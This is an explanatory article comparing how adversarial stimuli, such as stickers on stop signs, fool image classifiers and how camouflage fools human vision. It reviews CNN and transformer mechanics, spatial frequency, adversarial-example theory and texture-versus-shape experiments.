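# Why different stimuli fool machine vision and human vision: texture, spatial frequency, stickers on road signs, and camouflage

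## How image classifiers and human eyes turn an image into a label

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign", "bird" or "keyboard". Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on labelled photographs, and the good ones are about as accurate as people on ordinary photographs. But the images they get wrong are often easy for people, and people make mistakes of their own.

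Different things fool image classifiers and people. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a road-sign classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45". Anyone driving past would see a vandalised stop sign. But a person can look at a tree trunk and miss a moth that matches the colour of the bark.

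Stickers on a stop sign may fool a network because networks rely on fine surface texture, whereas people rely on shape, and the stickers leave the octagon unchanged. But a sticker is not obviously a change in fine texture, so the network's reliance on texture and its vulnerability to stickers could be separate weaknesses. To tell which is right, we need to know something about how each system turns light into a label.

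### Inside a convolutional network

A convolutional network, or CNN, receives a picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and passes small filters over it. Each filter is a grid of weights, often 3 by 3. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is large wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as a dark-to-light edge. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, which records where that pattern occurs. The next layer runs its own filters over these maps, so it responds to combinations, such as two edges that meet at a corner or stripes at a certain spacing.

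ResNet-50, one of the designs in He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, is a good example. It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer moves 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels across the image two pixels at a time, producing 64 maps of 112 by 112. The network then applies pooling, which *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) defines as summarising small regions by a single value, such as their average or maximum. ResNet-50 keeps the largest value in each 3-by-3 window, and the maps shrink to 56 by 56. Later stages shrink them to 28, 14 and finally 7 on a side, while increasing the number of maps to 2,048.

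The network then averages each map down to one number. This discards the map's rough record of where its pattern occurred and keeps only how much of it there was. A strong response in only one of the map's 49 cells gives the same average as a response one forty-ninth as strong in every cell.

The last layer multiplies the 2,048 averages by a set of weights for each of 1,000 labels and adds up the products. Each total is that label's logit, its raw score. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

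p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "stop" has a logit of 5, "speed limit" has 3, and all other labels have much lower logits. The probabilities of "stop" and "speed limit" are then about 0.88 and 0.12. If an alteration to the image lowers the first logit by 1.5 and raises the second by 1.5, the probabilities become about 0.27 and 0.73, and the label changes to "speed limit". This can happen even if the image doesn't look like a speed limit sign to anyone.

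A unit's receptive field is the region of the picture it can respond to, and it grows from layer to layer. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) give a formula for its size in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. The size starts at one pixel, and each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the product of the step sizes of all earlier layers. In ResNet-50, the first filter (7 wide, step 2), the pooling window (3 wide, step 2) and the first 3-wide filter after that give 1 + 6 + 2×2 + 2×4 = 19 pixels. By the last feature maps, the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image. The older networks AlexNet and VGG-16 reach 195 and 212. A late unit in ResNet-50 could therefore, in principle, respond to the whole outline of an object.

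In practice, pixels in the middle of a unit's receptive field affect its output much more than pixels at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain this by counting routes. With a one-dimensional image and four layers of filters two pixels wide, the top unit depends on five pixels, and the number of routes from each of them to the top is 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. With more layers, these counts approach a bell curve whose width grows with the square root of the number of layers. The nominal field grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the effective share of the field shrinks as the network deepens. The proof covers simplified networks with equal or random weights, and Luo and colleagues also found that training widens the effective field. The result therefore shows that CNNs start out with a strong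 bias towards local information, but I would not read it as proof that trained CNNs ignore outlines.

The network learns its filters from labelled photographs. Kaiming He and colleagues trained their networks on 1.28 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. Training starts from random weights. Each step runs a batch of images through the network and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces a penalty called the loss. The usual loss for an image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. Because this loss depends only on the probabilities given to the correct labels of the training photographs, it does not favour a cat's outline over the pattern of its fur if both identify the cat equally reliably.

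### Transformers and detectors

A vision transformer, or ViT, has much less of this built-in locality. The ViT in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 14 × 14 = 196 tiles. It turns each tile into a list of numbers and adds a code for the tile's position. In every layer, an operation called attention computes how much weight each tile should give every other tile and mixes in their contents using those weights. An extra slot that belongs to no tile collects information across the layers, and the network computes the logits from it.

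Two tiles at opposite corners can thus affect each other in the first layer. But the network must learn from data what is built into a CNN, including which tiles are neighbours. The transformers scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size when trained only on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. With 14 to 300 million images, they matched or beat the ResNets.

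Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured how far across an image attention reaches. In transformers trained on the largest dataset, the lowest layers mixed short-range and long-range attention, while the highest layers used only long-range attention. Large transformers trained on ImageNet alone did not learn short-range attention in their early layers, and they also performed worse. Local detail therefore seems useful to both convolutional networks and transformers, and long-range attention does not by itself make a transformer classify images by shape.

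Both designs can serve as classifiers, which label an object that somebody has already framed. A detector must also find the objects in a scene. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, divide detectors into fast one-stage models such as YOLO and two-stage models such as Faster R-CNN, which first propose regions and then label them. The difference between classifiers and detectors matters for the stop sign, because Eykholt and colleagues cropped the sign out of each image by hand before their network classified it. A reply from the same year, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), found that the altered signs did not fool standard detectors, but Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their method worked on YOLO.

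### Measuring how fine a pattern is

The fineness of a texture is usually measured by its spatial frequency, which is how many times brightness rises and falls across a given distance. *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart* gives the example of a beach, where low frequencies carry the boundary between sand and water, and high frequencies carry the pole of a parasol several metres away.

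The natural unit of spatial frequency for a network is cycles per image. One cycle needs at least one light pixel and one dark pixel, so a row of 224 pixels can hold at most 112 cycles. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) divides this range into seven bands, each one octave (a doubling of frequency) wide, with centres from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image.

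For the eye, spatial frequency is measured in cycles per degree of visual angle, because the size of the pattern on the retina depends on viewing distance. Cycles per degree equals cycles per image divided by the number of degrees the image spans. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark in which people saw images 3 degrees across. At that size, 28 cycles per image is 28 / 3 = 9.3 cycles per degree. If the same image were enlarged to 12 degrees, it would be 2.3 cycles per degree.

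| Cycles per image | Pixels per cycle (224-pixel image) | Cycles per degree at 3° | Cycles per degree at 12° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 14 | 16 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| 28 | 8 | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| 56 | 4 | 18.7 | 4.7 |
| 112 | 2 | 37.3 | 9.3 |

By the same arithmetic, a stop sign 76 cm across spans about 3.6 degrees at 40 feet and 0.57 degrees at 250 feet. A pattern that repeats 28 times across its face therefore has roughly 8 cycles per degree at 40 feet and 49 at 250 feet.

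A plain rectangular sticker a fifth as wide as the sign has most of its contrast at low spatial frequencies, around a few cycles per image, although its sharp edges add a little at higher frequencies. This is one reason to doubt that classifiers' sensitivity to fine detail explains why stickers fool them.

### What the eye passes on

The human eye loses detail before light reaches the retina. Light spreads as it passes through the pupil (diffraction), and the lens and cornea add optical errors. A wider pupil reduces diffraction but makes those errors worse. *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions* puts the best compromise at a pupil of about 2.5 mm. Neurons limit detail further. They too have receptive fields, and *The Pattern of Retinal Ganglion Cell Loss* explains that only neurons with the smallest fields can respond to the finest patterns the optics let through.

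The contrast sensitivity function sums up these losses. To measure it, an experimenter shows striped patterns of one frequency at a time and finds the faintest contrast a person can detect. Sensitivity is one divided by that threshold. Hou, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *The Contrast Sensitivity Function*, describe the curve as the boundary between visible and invisible patterns. Sensitivity usually peaks at 2 to 6 cycles per degree and falls at lower and higher frequencies, according to *Noise Provides New Insights on Contrast Sensitivity Function*.

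The human contrast sensitivity curve changes with brightness, colour, pattern size and distance from the centre of gaze. Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) modelled these changes in *castleCSF* using data from 18 studies. Wolff and colleagues note that the curve's peak also moves towards coarser patterns when an image appears only briefly.

Estimates of the upper limit of the eye's resolution also vary. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, used a sliding display to vary resolution continuously and found a limit of up to 94 pixels per degree, or 47 cycles per degree at two pixels per cycle. Older engineering figures range from 30 to 60 cycles per degree.

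Comparing these numbers with the table shows that whether a pattern is "invisible to humans" depends on how large the image appears. When a 224-pixel image spans 3 degrees, its finest pattern is at 37 cycles per degree, where people can see it only if the contrast is strong. At 12 degrees, the same pattern is at 9 cycles per degree, not far above the peak of human sensitivity, and a person can see it easily. A network has no such filter unless somebody adds one, so it receives every pattern the pixel grid can hold at full contrast.

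Sharp vision also covers only a small part of the scene. *Foveated near-eye display for mixed reality using liquid crystal photonics* gives a limit of 5 cycles per degree at 7.5 degrees from the centre of gaze, a sixth of its figure for the centre. *Sensor and Display Human Factors Based Design Constraints* notes that people still experience the whole scene as sharp. Rapid eye movements help by bringing one spot after another to the centre of gaze, several times a second. A classifier of the kind described above processes the entire image at one resolution in one pass. A person looking elsewhere, however, cannot make out the moth's fine markings, and the coarse view from the corner of the eye may contain nothing that draws their gaze to it.

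Finally, people organise what they see into figures and backgrounds. Neurons early in the visual cortex respond to short edges at particular angles. The visual system links edges that line up into contours, and treats a region inside a closed contour as a figure. Stickers on the face of a stop sign leave its eight sides intact, so people still see an octagon. The moth's markings line up with cracks in the bark, so the visual system links them to the cracks and doesn't separate the moth's outline from the trunk.

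### What an attack is, and what "fooled" can mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong while people still see the original content. The usual way to make one is to hold the model's weights fixed and adjust the image, whereas training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. If x is the image, δ the alteration, y the true label and f the classifier, an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, f(x + δ) ≠ y. A targeted attack needs f(x + δ) = y*, where y* is a wrong label the attacker chose beforehand, such as "Speed Limit 45". Targeted attacks are harder, so a success rate is difficult to interpret without knowing which kind of attack was measured.

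Attacks also differ in how much of the image they change. Many digital attacks change every pixel by an amount too small to notice. An adversarial patch, such as a sticker on a sign, changes only a small region but can be as strong and visible there as the attacker likes. A faint change over the whole scene would be useless on a road, because the attacker can't control the background and the camera may not register such a faint change.

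In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its weights, and can compute how each pixel affects each logit. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge but can use transfer, which means making the alteration for a model that is open to inspection and then trying it on the closed one. Wang and colleagues treat this as the realistic threat to production cars, whose software is secret.

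"Fooled" covers three failures. An observer can give an object the wrong label, miss an object that is there, or see one that is not, as people do with faces in clouds. Wang and colleagues call attacks that make a detector miss a sign "hiding" attacks, and those that make it detect a sign that isn't there "appearing" attacks. Stickers in the classifier experiments cause a wrong label, whereas camouflage mostly causes a miss.

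A plain classifier cannot overlook an object the way a person can, because its probabilities always add up to one and it therefore labels every picture, even one of bare bark. A person who walks past the moth has not noticed it, but might well pick "moth" if shown a close crop and a list of possible answers. To compare the stop sign with the moth fairly, an experimenter has to give the classifier and the person the same task, either naming a framed object or searching a scene for one.

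## Theory: why a trained classifier responds to signals people ignore

Adversarial examples puzzled researchers at first because classifiers mislabelled them with high confidence even when the alterations were too faint to see. Researchers initially suspected the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, or overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training images that do not recur in new ones. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for a simpler explanation, that adding up a very large number of inputs is enough to make a classifier vulnerable to these alterations.

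### How tiny changes add up

Take the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the products to get a score. Suppose an attacker may change every input by at most ε. The best plan is to raise each input that has a positive weight by ε and lower each input that has a negative weight by ε. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the score moves by

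ε × Σ|w| = ε × m × n

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. No single change exceeds ε, but the total grows with n.

A 224 by 224 RGB image has 150,528 inputs. If the weights have an average magnitude of 0.001 and ε is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale, the score moves by 0.0314 × 0.001 × 150,528, which is about 4.7. In the earlier stop-sign example, moving two logits by 1.5 each was enough to change the label.

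Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. When the sign of each change is random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical movement grows only with the square root of n. With weights of equal size, it is 0.0314 × 0.001 × 388, or about 0.012. The attacker's pattern is therefore nearly 400 times as effective as noise that looks equally faint. This is why a classifier can classify a grainy photograph correctly but misclassify a cleaner-looking one that contains the attacker's pattern.

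Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. They shifted each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, using the sign of that pixel's weight to choose the direction, and the error rate rose to 99%. People could still read the digits, and the added pattern did not look like anything that distinguishes a 3 from a 7.

In a deep network, which has no single list of weights, the gradient shows how a small change in each input would alter the loss. The *fast gradient sign method* of Goodfellow and colleagues changes every input by ε in the direction that raises the loss. When each input was shifted by the same quarter of its range, a deeper network mislabelled 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training that network on digits with random noise added hardly helped. It still mislabelled 86% to 90% of the shifted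 digits, as one would expect if random changes cancel out.

Deep networks are not really linear, though. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, more than a line in a random direction does. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) adds that less linear classifiers are no harder to fool. So linearity can't be the whole explanation. The arithmetic still shows how a large effect can come from many faint changes, but it does not explain why training would produce weights that respond to patterns people can't recognise.

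### Useful signals that break easily

Ilyas and colleagues propose that those patterns are real clues to the correct label. They define a *feature* as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they sort features as follows:

- A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label: E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, where E is the average over images.
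- It is *robustly useful* if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image: E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.
- It is *useful but non-robust* if it correlates with the label on ordinary images and the attacker can destroy or reverse that correlation.

Suppose every cat photograph contained a faint pattern that changed pixel brightness by two steps, and no dog photograph did. The pattern would identify cats perfectly, but an attacker able to change each pixel by up to three steps could erase it from a cat photograph or add it to a dog photograph. Ordinary training would still use the pattern, because its loss function doesn't favour one kind of cue over another.

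To find out whether real photographs contain such signals, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training set of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They started with a network trained adversarially to resist small attacks. For each training image, they took an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until the network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the original image. They gave the new picture the original's label. In principle, the picture's only clues to that label were the ones the robust network used. They then trained a fresh network on these pictures in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the features of a standard network.

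The table shows the share of test images that each network labelled correctly. Attack size here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the inputs. An attack of size 0.5 spread evenly over 3,072 inputs changes each input by a little over two brightness steps.

| Training | No attack | Attack of 0.25 | Attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
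| Images rebuilt from a standard network's features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Images rebuilt from a robust network's features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the training images made an ordinarily trained network much harder to fool, so vulnerability depends partly on the data. However, the rebuilt images provided only some of the benefit of adversarial training.

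In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each photograph by at most 0.5 until a standard classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then saved it under that label. In one version, each class moved to the next class on the list, so photographs of cats were labelled "deer" and photographs of birds were labelled "cat". Every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures still labelled 43.7% of unaltered test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, the figure was 63.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the network scored 64.4% with the shifted labels and 87.9% with the random ones.

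A network trained on wrong labels can still classify real photographs correctly if it learns the faint signal that the attack added. In the shifted set, both that signal and the visible cat predict the label "deer". A network that learned only the visible cat would label every real cat a deer and get almost nothing right. To recognise real deer, the new network must have learned the faint signal, and real photographs of deer must contain it too.

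A control experiment supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a robust network, meaning one whose labels seldom change under such small alterations, so the alterations carried little of the faint signal. The new network then learned the shifted labels, such as "deer" for cats, and gave them to 65.5% of the test photographs. It gave only 5.8% their true labels.

The theory also explains why attacks transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar photographs will pick up similar faint signals, so an alteration that exploits those signals should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that those that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also fooled most often by attacks made for the original network.

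### Features or bugs?

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment and published six replies with the authors' answers. The dispute was about what the mislabelled-image results meant. Two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, had been sceptical but independently reproduced the results, according to Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

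Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the attack also added faint traces of ordinary, visible cues. With random labels, even a slight trace could help, because nothing else visible predicts the label. A simple classifier he trained on ten features that provably withstand small attacks reached 23.5% on the random-label set but only 6.8%, below chance, on the shifted-label set. The 43.7% result is therefore more reliable, and the 63.3% result probably overstates what non-robust features can do.

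*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the alterations were not needed. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it was right about 63% of the time, and had it label the training photographs. He kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with their wrong labels. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs scored 49.7% on the normal test. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, so the new network partly copies the old one. Ilyas et al. replied that they had meant this kind of copying of features. If the first network calls a horse on grass a frog because the picture is green, the second learns that green suggests frogs, which is often true.

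Some adversarial examples carry no useful signal and exploit only a quirk of one network, as Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built attacks that pushed one network towards a wrong label while keeping ten other networks on the right one. These attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time, about as often as standard attacks did, but they caused the same error in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard attacks. When he repeated the mislabelled-image experiment with them, the new network gave 2.5% of images their true label and 75.9% the shifted label.

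Nakkiran also trained a network that was easy to fool even though the data contained no fragile signal. His images were all black or all white apart from slight noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A good classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when he trained a network until it also fitted nearly all the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel altered its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

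Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They wrote that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They had argued that removing bugs would not remove the problem, because some attacks exploit signals that really predict the label. They also took the failure of Nakkiran's examples to transfer as further evidence that transfer depends on shared features.

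That answer seems right as far as it goes, but it is a large concession. How much a new network learns from the faint signal depends on the attack. In Nakkiran's run with a standard attack that changed each input by up to 8/255, the new network gave 23.7% of the photographs their true labels and 40.4% the shifted ones, so it learned more from the visible cues than from the faint ones. For road signs, however, the useful features matter more than the bugs, because black-box attacks rely on transfer between networks, and a quirk of one network is little help in fooling another.

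### Shortcut learning

A predictive cue can mislead a classifier even when it is easy to see. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test images from the same source as the training images but fails on images from elsewhere. In their toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images of this kind but did no better than guessing once position no longer matched the object. It had learned to classify by position, which no test with the same arrangement could have revealed.

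Larger systems also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that identified which hospital an X-ray came from (in some cases by a metal token on the scan) and relied on that hospital's pneumonia rate. More data rarely helps, since most photographs of grazing cows contain grass. With the usual loss function, a network also tends to stop learning once it has found a simple cue that works. Geirhos and colleagues attribute adversarial examples at least partly to shortcut learning.

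Animals take shortcuts too. Rats in one experiment seemed to tell the colours of a maze's walls apart, but they were smelling the paint. People, however, do not simply use whichever cue predicts best. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people and CNNs to sort new figures, made of coloured patches, into five categories. Both the overall shape and a second cue, such as a patch of a certain colour at a certain place, predicted the category. In half of the experiments the second cue predicted it better, because 20% of the training figures had no overall shape that indicated their category.

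People relied on shape and missed the local cues, although these were plainly visible. They failed to learn the local cues even when no shape competed with them, and even when the experimenters told them what kind of cue to look for. Some people did use overall colour instead of shape. The CNNs relied on the non-shape cues over shape, and did so more as those cues became more predictive. This included a CNN that earlier training had biased towards shape. People can therefore ignore a signal that their eyes detect. They seem to bring a strong preference for shape to a new task, whereas the cues a CNN uses depend on its training data.

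It is less certain why people have this preference. One plausible reason is that human vision developed for more than naming objects. *Learning to See by Moving* (Agrawal, Carreira and Malik, 2015) starts from the view that organisms developed vision in order to move and act. Someone reaching for a cup has to judge its form and distance, and the pattern on its surface is a poor guide to either. The cup's solid shape also stays the same as the person walks around it, even though its outline changes. A network that only has to output "cup" does not need to judge the cup's distance or work out its solid shape.

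Agrawal and colleagues trained networks to estimate how the camera had moved between images. Given the same number of training images, the features these networks learned compared well with features learned from labels, including for recognising objects. More recently, *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* reported that models trained on several views of a scene and on information about the observer's motion matched 350 people at judging three-dimensional shape, while standard vision models fell well short. The models' outputs also predicted which images people would get wrong and how long they would take. This is good evidence that the training task affects how human-like a model's perception of shape becomes, though a model that matches people on shape may still be vulnerable to attack.

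### Newer theory

Work from 2025 and 2026 has strengthened the case that useful features only partly explain why networks are vulnerable. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) shows that adversarial examples exist for networks with random weights, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes a similarly general case. A network with random weights has learned nothing from photographs, so its vulnerability can't come from predictive signals in them. Some of the weakness seems to come from the architecture, and training on fragile signals adds to it.

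Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. The features therefore overlap, and a change to one disturbs others. Many small disturbances could add up to a wrong label. In toy models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a full-sized image classifier, they showed only that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition, so it is still unclear whether superposition causes the vulnerability of real classifiers or only accompanies it.

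Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked instead at the whole set of images that a network would confidently call, say, a cat. They started from random noise, adjusted it until the network was 90% confident, and repeated this many times. They then measured in how many independent directions the resulting images varied, using

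d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance in one direction. If all the variation lies in one direction, d is 1. If it is equal in every direction, d is the number of inputs. For photographs of one ImageNet class, d was about 20. For the images that a standard ResNet-50 assigned to one class, it was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. A set that spreads in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so a small step from a photograph of a dog can end among the network's "cats".

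Across 18 networks, the ones that resisted attacks better had sets with fewer dimensions, as the theory predicts. The evidence for a contrast with human vision is weaker. The photographs are only a small sample of what a person would accept as a cat, which also includes cat photographs covered in grain. The network's images began as random noise and probably kept much of its variety. Still, most of the network's images looked like noise to people, which is hard to explain if the network and people accept similar images as cats. Only the most robust networks produced recognisable animals, and only for a few classes.

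### Neither texture nor stickers follow

All these theories predict that a classifier will respond to some signals that people ignore, but none requires those signals to be fine textures. Whether a feature is non-robust depends only on how well it predicts the label and how easily a small change to the image can reverse it. A faint tint over the whole image would qualify, even though it is about as coarse as a signal can be. Nakkiran gives the example of aeroplanes, which usually appear against blue sky, so an attack that turns a dog into a plane may make the picture slightly bluer.

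Haohan Wang and colleagues have proposed that the signals people ignore lie mainly at high spatial frequencies, but this needs to be tested experimentally. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a reason for caution. When he separated photographs of trucks and frogs into simple linear patterns, the high-frequency ones were easier to disrupt but less useful for telling the two apart. He found no single pattern that was both fragile and very useful, but he could make one by adding many weak, fragile patterns together. A classifier may therefore rely on a sum of many parts that mean little individually.

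Stickers fall outside the theory for a different reason. Ilyas and colleagues allowed a total change of at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of 1.7, so even a tiny sticker would exceed the limit. A sticker can therefore disrupt a feature that counts as robust by their definition.

Suppose a sticker covers 5% of a 224-pixel image, about 7,500 inputs, and changes each by half the brightness range. In a linear classifier, if each change matches the sign of its weight, the score moves by 0.5 × 0.001 × 7,500, or about 3.8, nearly as much as the faint attack on the whole image. But where the signs vary from pixel to pixel, the sticker needs a fine speckle to match them. A plain black sticker on a light background lowers every input beneath it, so if the signs are randomly mixed, the effects mostly cancel and the score moves by only about 0.04. A plain sticker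 can work on a linear classifier only if most of the weights beneath it share a sign over a broad area, which would make the classifier sensitive to a coarse pattern rather than a fine texture.

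## Experiments that set texture against shape

In ordinary photographs, shape and texture nearly always indicate the same object. A cat's outline comes with cat fur, so a classifier that answers "cat" could be using either, and its accuracy does not show which. In 2018, two groups of researchers published tests on images in which shape and texture conflict. Their results led to the widely repeated claim that CNNs classify by texture and people by shape. Later experiments have cast doubt on the claim about CNNs.

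### The cue-conflict experiment

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first tested people and CNNs on 160 colour photographs of objects on white backgrounds, and on greyscale copies, black silhouettes and edge drawings made from them. People and CNNs did equally well on the colour and grey versions, but the CNNs did much worse than people on silhouettes and worse still on edges. These results could not settle whether CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, because CNNs often fail on any kind of image that was missing from their training, whatever cues it contains. Geirhos and colleagues therefore wanted images that looked more like photographs but whose shape and texture indicated different objects.

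Style transfer produced these images by adjusting the pixels of a picture until it met two targets inside a trained CNN. The picture's feature maps had to resemble those of a "content" photograph, such as one of a cat, which fixed where things were. The correlations between its feature maps had to resemble those of a "style" photograph, such as one of elephant skin. These correlations record which patterns occur together but not where, so they carry over the surface without the layout. A standard ResNet-50 gave the resulting cat with elephant skin a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, and its top three labels included no kind of cat.

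The experiment used 16 categories: five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six other objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). There were five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of shape and texture, or 1,280 in total. The analysis excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category. "Texture" here meant any image region whose statistics are the same throughout. For animals this was skin or fur, but for manufactured objects it was often many objects of the same kind, such as rows of bottles.

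Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, at 3 degrees across. A burst of visual noise followed, to limit the later feedback processing that these CNNs lack. They then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither cue and told them that there was no right answer. For the networks, the researchers mapped the 1,000 ImageNet labels onto the same 16 categories. They then calculated

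shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

and ignored answers that matched neither cue. People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

CNNs can also learn to rely on shape. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, it had a shape bias of 81%. They therefore attributed the usual preference for texture to the training data, not the design of the network.

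### Local shape, and the part played by training

The other study from that year already pointed to a different explanation. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. The top label from VGG-19, another CNN, matched the shape for five images, the texture for four and neither for the other 31. VGG-19 gave the shape a higher probability than the texture for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but for only 3 of the 20 animals. It also labeled none of 40 outline drawings correctly, and "envelope" was among its top five labels for 19 of them.

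In their final experiment, Baker and colleagues tested local and global shape separately. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper by the same researchers, reports that they started from silhouettes the networks had classified correctly. When they rearranged the parts of each silhouette, which destroyed the overall shape but kept many of the local edges, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they changed the local contours but left the overall shape intact, people had no difficulty and the networks failed. The researchers concluded that CNNs use the relations between nearby edges but have no access to global shape.

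Saying that these networks have "no access" to shape may be too strong. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, fixed the weights of a trained ResNet-50 and fitted a simple classifier to its last feature maps. The classifier identified the shape category of a cue-conflict image 66.2% of the time and the texture category 80.9% of the time. Shape accuracy dropped after the step that averages each map over all positions. In AlexNet, shape was easier to recover than texture. Both networks therefore carried a good deal of information about shape that their answers did not reflect, although some of it may have been local shape.

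Shape was not hard for CNNs to learn either. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on Navon figures, large letters built from small copies of another letter, and the networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. The bias toward texture therefore seemed to come from training on ImageNet, particularly from a routine step called random cropping. This step adds variety to the training images by cutting a random piece from each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarging it to full size, so a crop from a dog's flank shows fur but no outline.

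Hermann and colleagues raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% by training it on centre crops instead of random ones. When they kept the random crops but made each cover at least 64% of the image, added colour distortion, blur and noise, and trained for longer, shape bias reached 62.2%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Replacing the convolutions with a local form of attention made little difference, giving a shape bias of 20.2%, against 23.2% for a matched CNN.

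The training images mattered more than the labels, although the labels were a plausible suspect because ImageNet has many breeds of dog that differ more in coat than in outline. A network that learned its features without labels scored 37.0%, and one trained with labels on similarly altered photographs scored 40.4%.

### Objections to the cue-conflict images

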